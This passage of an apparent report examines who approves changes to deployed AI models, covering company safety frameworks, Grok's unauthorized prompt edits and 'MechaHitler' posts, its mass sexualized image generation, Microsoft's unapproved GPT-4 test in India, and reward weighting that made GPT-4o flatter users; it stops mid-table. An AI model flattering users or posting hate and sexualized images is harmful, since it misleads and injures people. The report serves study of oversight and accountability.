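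The August post sets a more concrete rule for stopping than anything in the framework. If monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This lets people who can act in time stop a system without waiting for the chief executive. The rule covers only work inside the company, so it would not apply to a prompt edit in ChatGPT.

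In November 2026 OpenAI also brought in outsiders. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce work on site to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

### What OpenAI requires after a release

OpenAI's older framework covers updated deployments as well as new ones, but only if they might reach a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards do not address. One example is "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model," such as releasing the weights or adding major features, if the earlier safety reports would no longer apply. A large change to a filter could qualify. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model is covered in doubtful cases, but the framework does not make anyone responsible for bringing those cases to the group.

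Small model updates need review if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability," but staff may not discover such an increase unless they test for it. According to a footnote, a model fine-tuned from one below the "High" capability level will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a big improvement.

OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users ten days after publishing this framework. Flattery would not have triggered a review, because the framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI had removed persuasion from that list in the new version of the framework, leaving it to other policies.

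The broadest approval requirement is in an appendix on security. For models at the High level, OpenAI calls for a formal process to ensure that "all modifications to systems, applications, and infrastructure" are authorized, documented, tested and approved before deployment. More than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure, and the company should keep records and be able to restore the previous state. Read literally, the requirement covers every way of changing the system, including a one-line prompt edit. But the appendix doesn't specify who gives the approval or what they should test for.

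The table sets out how the three documents treat each kind of change.

| Change after release | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | Not mentioned; reported later if it is a noteworthy change to a safeguard | Not among the triggers for safety review; the security appendix requires approval for High-level models, by no specified person | Not mentioned; a new assessment if the model's use materially increases risk |
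| Fine-tune | New risk analysis if the model is "significantly more capable"; the officer approves "relevant" decisions | Review if capability rises unexpectedly; otherwise ordinarily exempt if the original was below High | Updated report if capabilities "materially change through further post-training" |
| Filter change | Fixed minimum for chemical and biological safeguards; noteworthy changes reported later | Review if the earlier safety reports no longer apply | Updated report if the change undermines the case for accepting the risk |

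The entries in the last column apply to models covered by EU law. They require OpenAI to reassess the risk and update its report, but not to get anyone's permission before the change.

### Google DeepMind's unnamed body

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets out protocols for severe risks from highly capable models. For the most dangerous capabilities, staff prepare safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. According to ConductAtlas's summary, an "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve the safety case before the model becomes generally available.

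This is a real veto, because there is no general release without the approval. But an outsider cannot tell from that phrase which body has the veto, who sits on it or whether its members also run the product. The requirement is also tied to general availability, so as worded it would not require a new approval for a prompt edit to a model already on sale. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the new governance section thin and noted how much the framework depends on internal judgment. It was more positive about security, where the new version adds protection against insider threats for some risks, whereas Anthropic had narrowed one of its standards the year before.

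### Why the companies keep the frameworks narrow

All three companies deliberately limit their frameworks to severe risks. Anthropic wants its policy to focus on the measures that matter most for catastrophic risks, and covers other obligations in separate documents. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and says this high threshold helps the worst risks get the attention they deserve. Google DeepMind (2025) reserves its most rigorous governance for critical threats.

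When Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six in 2024, it explained that the shorter interval had led teams to test more often but less thoroughly. Sending every prompt edit to the same experts would probably have a worse effect, and most prompt edits have no bearing on whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

There is also an honesty argument. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily have taken the earlier policy for a binding promise, although the company had always been able to revise it. Williams and Freund disliked that the rewrite dropped an implied commitment to pause development if risks became unacceptable, but on balance they preferred a policy that admits its limits to one the company would not follow. The same reasoning could apply to a rule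 requiring executive approval for every edit, which staff would soon learn to ignore.

Even approval for severe risks has a weakness, because it depends on safeguards that staff can easily change. Anthropic relies on classifiers to stop people from using its models to make biological weapons. OpenAI's safety reports can rely on refusals, monitoring and limits on who gets access. If someone loosens one of these safeguards after approval, the model runs under conditions that its approvers did not assess. Limiting the frameworks to severe risks is therefore easier to defend than requiring approval only at release.

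### Rules for everyday behavior: Microsoft and Meta

Outside the severe risks, companies set standards for their models in other documents, which also raise questions about who approved what. Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to a report that month in *THE Journal*, the draft puts human control ahead of capability and finishing a task, and requires models to accept being shut down. Microsoft had not yet used it in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Until then, customers can learn from the code how Microsoft wants its future models to behave, but they cannot assume that the current ones were trained to follow it.

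In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, already in use, that gave staff and contractors detailed rules for what the company's chatbots could acceptably say. The rules allowed the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages allowing these conversations after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies.

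Nobody had bypassed the approvers in this case. An employee who trained a chatbot to the standard would have had written permission from three departments for behavior that, by Meta's account, its own policies prohibited. The list of departments was still useful because it showed where to start asking how the passages were approved, but it did not show who in each department had read them.

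## Prompt and code edits outside review: Grok in 2025

Three times in 2025, someone changed the prompt or code around the chatbot Grok, and its maker, xAI, later disowned the result. Elon Musk runs xAI, which also owns the social network X, formerly Twitter. People can tag Grok in a post on X and get a public reply, so outsiders noticed these changes quickly. xAI has explained in some detail what went wrong, but has said much less about who was responsible.

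### February: an instruction about Musk and Trump

In February, within about a week of Grok 3's release, an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of its system prompt. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reported that the prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation."

Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI who led its engineering, confirmed that the line was real. He wrote that an employee had added it, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation," and that this person had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. Babuschkin also wrote that xAI had removed the line as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk "was not involved at any point" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

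Babuschkin thought the episode reflected well on xAI. "The system is working as it should," he wrote, meaning that the company let users read its prompts. That openness exposed the edit, but only after it had started to affect answers. He blamed a new colleague's judgment rather than a release process that let one person change the prompt alone. He didn't explain whether xAI required approval for such changes, or who would have given it.

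### May: the "white genocide" replies

On May 14 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory about attacks on white farmers, in replies to unrelated posts. One user asked about a picture of a dog and got a long answer about the killing of farmers. Another got something similar after asking about a baseball player's performance, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

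xAI responded the next day with a statement, which VentureBeat reproduced in full. At about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X. The edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies and values. By the time of the statement, xAI had reversed the edit, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported.

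The company made three promises:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review.
- A monitoring team would work around the clock to deal with bad answers that automated systems had missed.

"Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident," xAI wrote. It did not say who circumvented the process, how they did it, what text they added, or whether anyone faced consequences. It is also unclear whether the review process was new since February or whether the earlier edit had bypassed it too.

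The only version of the text added to Grok's prompt came from Grok itself. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing “white genocide” into conversations* gives the wording, which includes an instruction to "accept the narrative" as real, but warns that chatbots often make such things up. On May 15 Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested that this might have been a side effect of an instruction to distrust mainstream accounts, but the evidence for that instruction also came from Grok.

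### July: old instructions return

Over the July 4 weekend, xAI edited Grok's published prompt, adding an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X*). On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler." xAI suspended Grok's replies on X that day.

When xAI apologized late on July 11, it blamed something else. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company had updated "an upstream code path" for the bot at about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7. Upstream code runs before the model and prepares what it receives. The update unexpectedly brought back a set of deprecated instructions, meaning old ones that xAI had stopped using, and they stayed live for 16 hours. Staff ran ablations, tests in which they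 removed parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered, and identified three as the cause:

- Grok should "tell it like it is" and not worry about offending politically correct people.
- It should work out the tone, context and language of a post and answer in kind.
- It should reply "just like a human" and hold the reader's interest, without repeating what the post had already covered.

xAI said these lines made Grok put an engaging reply ahead of its core values and match the earlier posts in a thread, including any hate speech, though none of the lines mentions Jews or Hitler. Musk had given a less detailed explanation on July 9, when he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts."

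The line added over the holiday weekend could also have contributed. The timing somewhat favors xAI's explanation, because the line had been in the prompt for a day or more before the code update, and the worst posts followed the update. But the new line and the old instructions were active together and could have combined as pairs of harmless updates did in the work of Zhang and colleagues. xAI has not published the results of its ablations, so outsiders cannot separate the effects of the two. If the new line contributed, an edit that xAI had made openly was partly at fault.

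xAI removed the old code, reorganized the system and published the new prompt. It did not explain who wrote or approved the update, what tests it had passed, or why working code could still load discarded instructions.

xAI's promises from May did not prevent the failure. A check on prompt edits might not have applied to the update, since it changed code. The monitoring team should have helped, because it was meant to catch bad answers whatever their cause. But by xAI's account, the update went live at 11 PM and staff noticed the bad replies "on the morning of July 8." The bot was turned off sixteen hours after the update, at about 3 PM, so at least three hours passed after staff noticed the problem. xAI hasn't explained whether the overnight team missed the posts or lacked the authority to stop them.

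### The four questions applied

| Question | February | May 14 | July 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could make the change? | One employee, acting alone | Someone able to get around code review | Someone able to release upstream code |
| Who had to approve it? | A colleague, Babuschkin implied | A code reviewer | xAI has not said |
| Who knew of it? | The employee, then users | Unknown until the replies began | Staff knew of the update, but apparently not of the instructions it brought back |
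| Who could reverse it? | xAI, soon after users complained | xAI, by the next day | xAI, which turned the bot off after 16 hours |

If xAI's accounts are right, someone below the people accountable for Grok changed its prompt in February and again in May without the approval xAI expected, and nobody with authority over the prompt knew. xAI described the result of the July update as unintended but never called the update itself unauthorized. An engineer may have followed every rule, and a reviewer may have approved the code without seeing the instructions it would load. In that case, the reviewer would have had the authority to sign off but not the knowledge to use it.

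In February, Babuschkin answered questions under his own name. In May and July, company accounts gave the explanations, and no named person took responsibility for either change. xAI was transparent by Bovens's definition, but its readers had no power to demand names.

### Influence from the top

After the May incident, a *Rolling Stone* writer asked Grok whether the rogue employee was Musk. Grok replied that the boss "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern." A chatbot cannot know who edited its prompt, so the reply is worthless as evidence, but the head of a company can indeed tell his staff what to change.

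Musk often complains in public about Grok's answers. In June 2025, after a user objected to an answer that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier, he accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. On July 10 Grok named polarization fueled by misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization. Musk apologized for "this idiotic response" and said he would fix it by morning (Latin Times, *Musk rails against own idiotic AI chatbot model declaring misinformation biggest threat*, 2025). Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, which WBUR (2025) noted was in line with Musk's position.

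*The New York Times* measured the effect of such changes in an analysis published in September 2025. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its API. They added the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, to recreate earlier versions of the chatbot. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose without "neutral statistics" under the May 16 prompt, but named the left under the July 6 prompt, which invited politically incorrect claims.

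By July 11, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage of the *Times* article that FlowingData quotes. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that xAI's first update after the "MechaHitler" posts shifted the answers significantly to the left, and that the company reversed this within days.

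The design is a good way to find out what a prompt does because the questions stay the same while the prompt changes. If the answers shift consistently over many runs, the prompt is the most likely cause. Old replies from X would be much harder to interpret because the users' wording and the surrounding threads would have varied too. The reporters also asked the same questions of a business version of Grok that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini, which is further evidence that much of the slant came from the prompt.

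But the recreated chatbot may have differed from the one people had used. The API may have run a different model from the one on X on a given date, and the reporters could test only the prompts they had.

The method also can't show who wrote a line or on whose orders. In the fertility case, the public record consists of Musk's complaint, his promise and a changed answer. That is strong circumstantial evidence of his influence, but the record doesn't include the decision itself. A third of the answers moved left, so whoever wrote the prompts had only rough control over their effects.

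Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, said he often showed her messages in which he told xAI engineers to make Grok more "based," slang for unapologetically blunt or politically incorrect. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin quote her in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* and note that she is in a custody battle with him.

Even if Musk ordered the July edits, they would not necessarily count as a divergence, since he runs the company and there is no report that he overruled a reviewer. The question of whom he answers to would remain. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine AI companies in July 2026, gave xAI an F for governance and accountability. Three other companies also got an F, and Anthropic got a B.

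### Did publishing the prompts work?

xAI deserves some credit for publishing its prompts at all. Of the eight companies compared in the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), only xAI and Anthropic did so as of November 2025.

Publishing the prompts also helped outsiders catch changes. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported on July 8 that the new prompt told Grok to assume the media were biased, days after xAI added the line. The *Times* analysis also relied on xAI's old prompts. But outsiders can only complain about a published prompt. xAI withdrew the line about politically incorrect claims after the July 8 posts, and by July 15 it had restored a prompt that allowed such claims.

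Published prompts are useful only if they match the ones that are running, and in July xAI's didn't. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that one of the three lines xAI blamed, the one about telling it like it is, appeared nowhere in the history of its published prompts, so reading every version on GitHub would not have revealed it. Willison called xAI's manual process for updating the files inadequate and suggested that the public repository update automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt. That would record ordinary edits, though possibly not instructions that other code inserts later.

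Training can also change a model's behavior in ways that don't show in the prompt. When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, users saw in its displayed reasoning log that it often searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as abortion or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Its prompt didn't tell it to do this and, for contentious subjects, asked for sources representing all sides. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI explained that the model, when asked what it thought, tried to align itself with its maker. The company added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis, and promised in a note there to fix the underlying model.

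Something similar may have happened after the February edit. xAI took out the instruction about Musk and Trump, but in tests in April, Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of them, though xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some other hidden control. A newer model or different search results could also explain the difference. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about controls other than the prompt.

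xAI's repository also did not cover every product. The Future of Life Institute listed its contents in November 2025 as prompts for the chat assistants, the bot on X, a feature that explains posts, and text that xAI inserts for API customers. The list had no prompts for Grok's companion characters. Those had come to light by another route, when 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's own website was exposing them. One of them told a character to convince users that a secret cabal controls the world.

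xAI promised to update the files regularly, but does not seem to have kept that up in 2026. At the end of May, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the repository, dated the last change to six months earlier, although its own description still called the repository "actively updated." Either xAI had left all these prompts alone for half a year or the public copies were out of date. The first seems unlikely for a company that had revised its prompt several times in a single month.

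In July 2026 xAI released the entire code of a different product, its programming tool Grok Build. Users had discovered that the tool was uploading whole folders of their files to xAI's cloud storage, and one reported that these included passwords and private documents. xAI disabled the uploads, Musk promised to delete the data, and the company then released the code, which Willison (2026) presumed was meant to regain trust. Outsiders can learn more from complete code than from a prompt file, including how the software assembles what the model receives, but the release did not include the code for the chatbot on X.

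### Who decided on image editing?

Grok's largest scandal involved a product launch rather than a prompt edit. In December 2025 xAI merged its image-editing tools into X, which let anyone with an account ask Grok to alter a photograph. Users asked it to undress women and children, and Grok posted the results publicly.

*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between December 31 and January 8, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. It estimated that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, found 101 sexualized images of children in a random sample of 20,000 and projected a total of more than 23,000 from that sample.

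xAI's written rules prohibited much of this. Its acceptable use policy banned pornographic likenesses of people and the sexualization of children. xAI (2025) had also updated its framework for significant and catastrophic risks on December 30, the day before Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini and interest in the feature exploded. But a ban on what users may request does not limit what the software will produce.

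No public account identifies who approved the launch or set the limits on what Grok would draw, but reporters have learned more about the pressure on those decisions. Former employees told Siddiqui and colleagues that Musk had repeatedly championed a new metric, "user active seconds," in meetings, and that xAI had loosened its limits on sexual material and ignored internal warnings. A source told CNN that Musk "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image generator at a staff meeting some weeks before the scandal. Gold reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’* that three people who had worked on safety, including the head of product safety, announced around the same time that they were leaving.

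Most of these sources are anonymous, and none describes Musk ordering the launch. He said he was not aware of Grok generating any naked images of minors, and that it would refuse to produce anything illegal.

The clearest gap between accountability and control was inside the merged company, between X and xAI. X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images, but they struggled to work out which xAI team to contact. According to Gold's sources, they had little or no oversight of what Grok posted. Yet when the images spread, X used its Safety account to promise the public that it would remove illegal material and suspend offenders. The safety teams could act on posts and accounts, but they had little control over the system producing the images. At xAI, the team responsible for preventing major harms had only two or three people for most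 of 2025.

xAI and X took longer than necessary to reverse course. On January 1 an xAI employee told a user who had complained that the team was looking into tighter safeguards. On January 8 X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images. About a week later X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. DW reported that this restriction would apply to everyone, including subscribers. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's separate app and website still let users make sexual content in private. xAI and X were clearly able to restrict the feature, but outsiders don't know who decided when to restrict it and how far to go.

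A lawsuit describes Musk's part in xAI's safety problems differently. Devin Kim, an engineer who left in September 2025, sued the company in June 2026, alleging that it had fired him for raising concerns about Grok. Kim's lawyers say Musk told xAI to obey the law and test its products properly, according to *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* (Bellan, 2026). They accuse Jimmy Ba, a cofounder who supervised Kim, of ignoring those directions. They also allege that Ba misrepresented a model in August 2025 to avoid testing required by law, until Musk intervened.

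These are one side's allegations, and Kim left before the image tools reached X. If he is right, some of the divergence at xAI came from a cofounder who disregarded the chief executive's instructions on safety, and Musk had less control over his company's practices than his public promises to fix Grok suggest.

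## When a review body is bypassed or outvoted: OpenAI from 2022 to 2025

Devin Kim's lawsuit accuses an xAI cofounder of misrepresenting a model to avoid testing. In May 2026 a court heard sworn testimony along similar lines about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. His former chief technology officer said he had wrongly told her that a new model could skip the Deployment Safety Board, OpenAI's joint review body with Microsoft.

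Earlier, Microsoft had tested a chatbot in India before the safety board approved the model inside it, and OpenAI's directors had heard that the safety board had approved several features when it had approved only some of them. By contrast, OpenAI did put the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users through the usual reviews, but released it even though some testers had doubts.

### The Deployment Safety Board

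Microsoft described the safety board in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit, which AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023) dates to October 26, 2023. Microsoft wrote that the two companies established the board's processes in 2021 because they expected to need a thorough safety review well before any law required one. They agreed on capability thresholds at which a model needed review before its "first release or downstream deployment." Downstream deployment means using the model in another product, so a Microsoft search engine running a sufficiently capable OpenAI model would need the board's review even if OpenAI had not yet released the model itself.

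For each review, staff from both companies documented in detail the risks they had identified, how they had measured them and what they had done to reduce them. Where appropriate, they included results from simulated attacks and outside evaluators. The review also covered the model's capabilities, which developers often don't fully know when training ends. Microsoft then ran its own review of the finished product, where it could add filters and other limits and test whether they worked.

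The arrangement gave OpenAI a say in how Microsoft used its models and Microsoft a say in what OpenAI released. But Microsoft's description does not name the board's members or explain how they settled disagreements between the two companies. It also doesn't mention any technical barrier that would stop either company from deploying a model without approval.

### The India test

In 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, described the test to *The New York Times* in June 2024 (reprinted in the NZ Herald). Some OpenAI employees believed the new Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft started the test without the safety board's approval, and that the board learned of it from reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users. By his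 account, the board then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new Bing more widely.

Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, and he had resigned that April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly. But he had no financial reason to exaggerate, since he had risked losing equity worth about $1.7 million by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticize the company.

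A complaint from the time fits part of his account. On November 23, 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta posted hostile replies from a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney on the company's support forum, including "you are irrelevant and doomed." Fortune (2023) could not authenticate the replies but noted that they resembled those that alarmed users of the new Bing in February 2023. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor to the new Bing chatbot. This evidence does not establish which model Sydney was running.

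Microsoft at first rejected Kokotajlo's account. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, told the *Times* that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. His reference to a predecessor is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's paper, which dated the joint board's processes to 2021 and listed GPT-4 among the models they had covered. The two statements could both be true if the board changed its name or form.

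Later reporting supports Kokotajlo. According to Windows Central, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without proper approval from the joint board. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz also covered the test in their April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation of Altman, which they discussed on a Lawfare podcast (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026)). According to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet that summarized the magazine's findings, Microsoft has now confirmed that it tested GPT-4 in Bing in India. Shaw's denial was therefore wrong on the main point.

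It is less clear who at OpenAI knew about the test. In Madhyamam's summary, OpenAI advised Microsoft against it, but OpenAI's leaders did not know at the time that it had gone ahead. Both can be true if the advice came from lower-level staff, or if Microsoft heard the objection and then started without telling anyone. Tasha McCauley, one of OpenAI's directors, found out informally after a meeting at which Altman had not mentioned the test. Jacob Hilton, who was a researcher at the company, told *The New Yorker* that the episode was "kind of completely ignored."

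The safety board had the authority to approve or refuse the test but no effective control over it, because Microsoft had the model, the product and the users. From OpenAI's side, this was an unusual case of another company holding the control, since Microsoft also made up half of the board and had helped write the rule it was in a position to ignore.

Piedmont Exedra reported that Elon Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, in the trial that produced the testimony about Altman. She testified that the model used in India had posed no great risk, but that the precedent mattered. OpenAI expected its models to become much more powerful, and a company that skips its review process while the stakes are low has less reason to expect its staff to follow it later.

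Campbell was judging the risk with hindsight. Part of the review's purpose was to find out what the model could do, so nobody in 2022 could have justified skipping it by saying the model was harmless. Arguably, a safety board should still delegate decisions about small trials of low-risk models. The two companies could have written such an exemption into their rules, and the India test would then have broken none of them.

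Microsoft's account of launching Bing Chat doesn't mention India. It describes many rounds of simulated attacks before a "limited release preview," and presents gradual release as a way to catch problems before most users encounter them. A trial in one country could serve that purpose well if the people running it pass on what they find. But according to Kokotajlo, the reviewers heard about the strange behavior from other people's reports.

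### What OpenAI's directors heard about GPT-4

OpenAI also had a board of directors, which could dismiss the chief executive. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy, later learned that the safety board had approved only one. This account comes from a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, as summarized in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. *The New Yorker* reported that Toner found this out by asking for the paperwork.

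Whether or not Altman lied, what the directors heard led them to believe that a review had ended when it had not. He may have misremembered, or assumed that approvals still in progress would come through. The episode is not evidence that OpenAI released the other two features without approval.

Toner has described this as a pattern. In a May 2024 podcast interview reported by Fortune (2024), she said Altman had repeatedly given the directors "inaccurate information about the formal safety processes" at the company. She also said OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without warning them. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified in court that the directors had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication," according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among* (2026). Their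 accounts of the ChatGPT launch agree, although neither woman is a neutral witness. Toner was one of the directors who removed Altman in 2023, and Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him.

In Bovens's terms, the directors were the forum and Altman was the actor who had to explain himself to them. They could question him, but they depended on his answers for most of what they knew about the safety board. Toner's request worked because the safety board kept records and she thought to ask about particular approvals. A director who trusted the briefing would have had no reason to check. If the safety board had reported its decisions directly to the directors, they could have found the error without being suspicious.

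The directors eventually dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board." They gave few details, and their concerns went beyond the safety reviews. Toner also cited his failure to tell them that he owned OpenAI's Startup Fund. Most of the staff demanded his return, Microsoft intervened, and he was back within days, with new directors on the board.

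The directors had more formal power over Altman than anyone else did, and they used it. But they failed to persuade the executives and employees, without whom there would have been little left of OpenAI to govern. The public explanation gave too little detail to help. If the directors had published a list of safety approvals that Altman had described wrongly, employees could at least have judged the complaint for themselves, though many might still have sided with him.

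### The exemption that Mira Murati checked

On May 6, 2026, the court in Oakland, California, heard recorded testimony from Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024 and briefly its chief executive during Altman's absence. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, Murati said Altman had once told her that OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no."

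Murati checked Altman's statement with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive and lawyer, and then made sure the model went through the safety board, according to AI Directory. This account has a weaker source than the rest of the story, but it fits her testimony that the statement was false.

As far as is known, the safety board reviewed this model and no divergence occurred. But it was a near miss that shows how easily a review can fail to happen. If Murati had believed Altman, nobody would have overruled the safety board, because nobody would have asked it for a decision. Its records would have contained no refusal, and perhaps no mention of the model.

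The power to decide which models need review can therefore matter as much as the power to approve them. Here the decision supposedly belonged to the lawyers, but Murati heard about it by word of mouth from an executive who had an interest in a quick release. A written exemption, signed by the lawyer who granted it and sent to the safety board, would have made the misstatement much more difficult. OpenAI's present framework has a similar gap, since nobody has to bring doubtful cases to the advisers who rule on them.

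Murati was testifying under penalty of perjury and had been close to the events, but she also runs a competing AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. She said Altman was "creating chaos" and told different people opposite things. When asked whether he had been candid with her by the fall of 2023, she answered "not always." But she also said that she had wanted him to remain chief executive, and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification of his removal, because she feared the company would fall apart. She would probably have left that out if she had only wanted to damage him.

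### The replies and the verdict

Altman took the stand the following week. Musk's lawyers confronted him with testimony from Murati, Toner and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. He replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). That reply defends his character in general but does not settle what he told Murati about the lawyers or what he told the directors about GPT-4.

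OpenAI's public reply to Kokotajlo in 2024 had been similarly general. Its spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems," and that employees could raise concerns in several ways, including an anonymous hotline. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers focused on Musk's legal claims. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that one of them, Sarah Eddy, told jurors in her closing argument that no evidence showed that Musk had attached restrictions to his donations or that OpenAI's leaders had committed to keeping the business a nonprofit. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that OpenAI could not win if the jurors did not believe Altman.

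Musk, who had cofounded OpenAI and now ran a competitor, sued in 2024 over its change from a nonprofit into a profit-making business. He sought $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft for OpenAI's charitable arm. On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The time limit for suing was three years, and the jury did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* noted that the jury also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its duties as a charity. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported.

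The verdict therefore neither confirms nor refutes the accounts of the safety board. Even a verdict on the merits might not have done so, because the claims concerned a charity's money and purpose rather than its release procedures. The trial did, however, produce sworn testimony giving Murati's account and Campbell's view of the India test. Most other public information about the board's work comes from journalists and former employees.

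### The GPT-4o update: what changed in training

The April 2025 update combined several improvements, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations, and newer data. Staff had tested many of these improvements separately first.

One of the changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. With only two reward signals, the calculation for each answer would look like this:

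total reward = (1 − *w*) × primary score + *w* × feedback score

Here *w* is the weight on users' feedback. Suppose an honest answer has a primary score of 0.8 but a feedback score of 0.4, because people dislike hearing that they are wrong. A flattering answer has a primary score of 0.6 and a feedback score of 0.9. If *w* is zero, the honest answer scores higher, 0.8 to 0.6. If *w* is 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64, and training pushes the model toward flattery. This happens whenever *w* is above 2/7, or about 0.29. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's real mixture had more signals, but the example shows how someone could train a model to flatter people without deciding to.

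In an early assessment, OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please or flatter the user. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### The GPT-4o update: review and launch

OpenAI described its review process a week after the launch. The table lists each stage and, where the company reported it, what happened to this update.

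| Stage | What it checked | Result for the April update |
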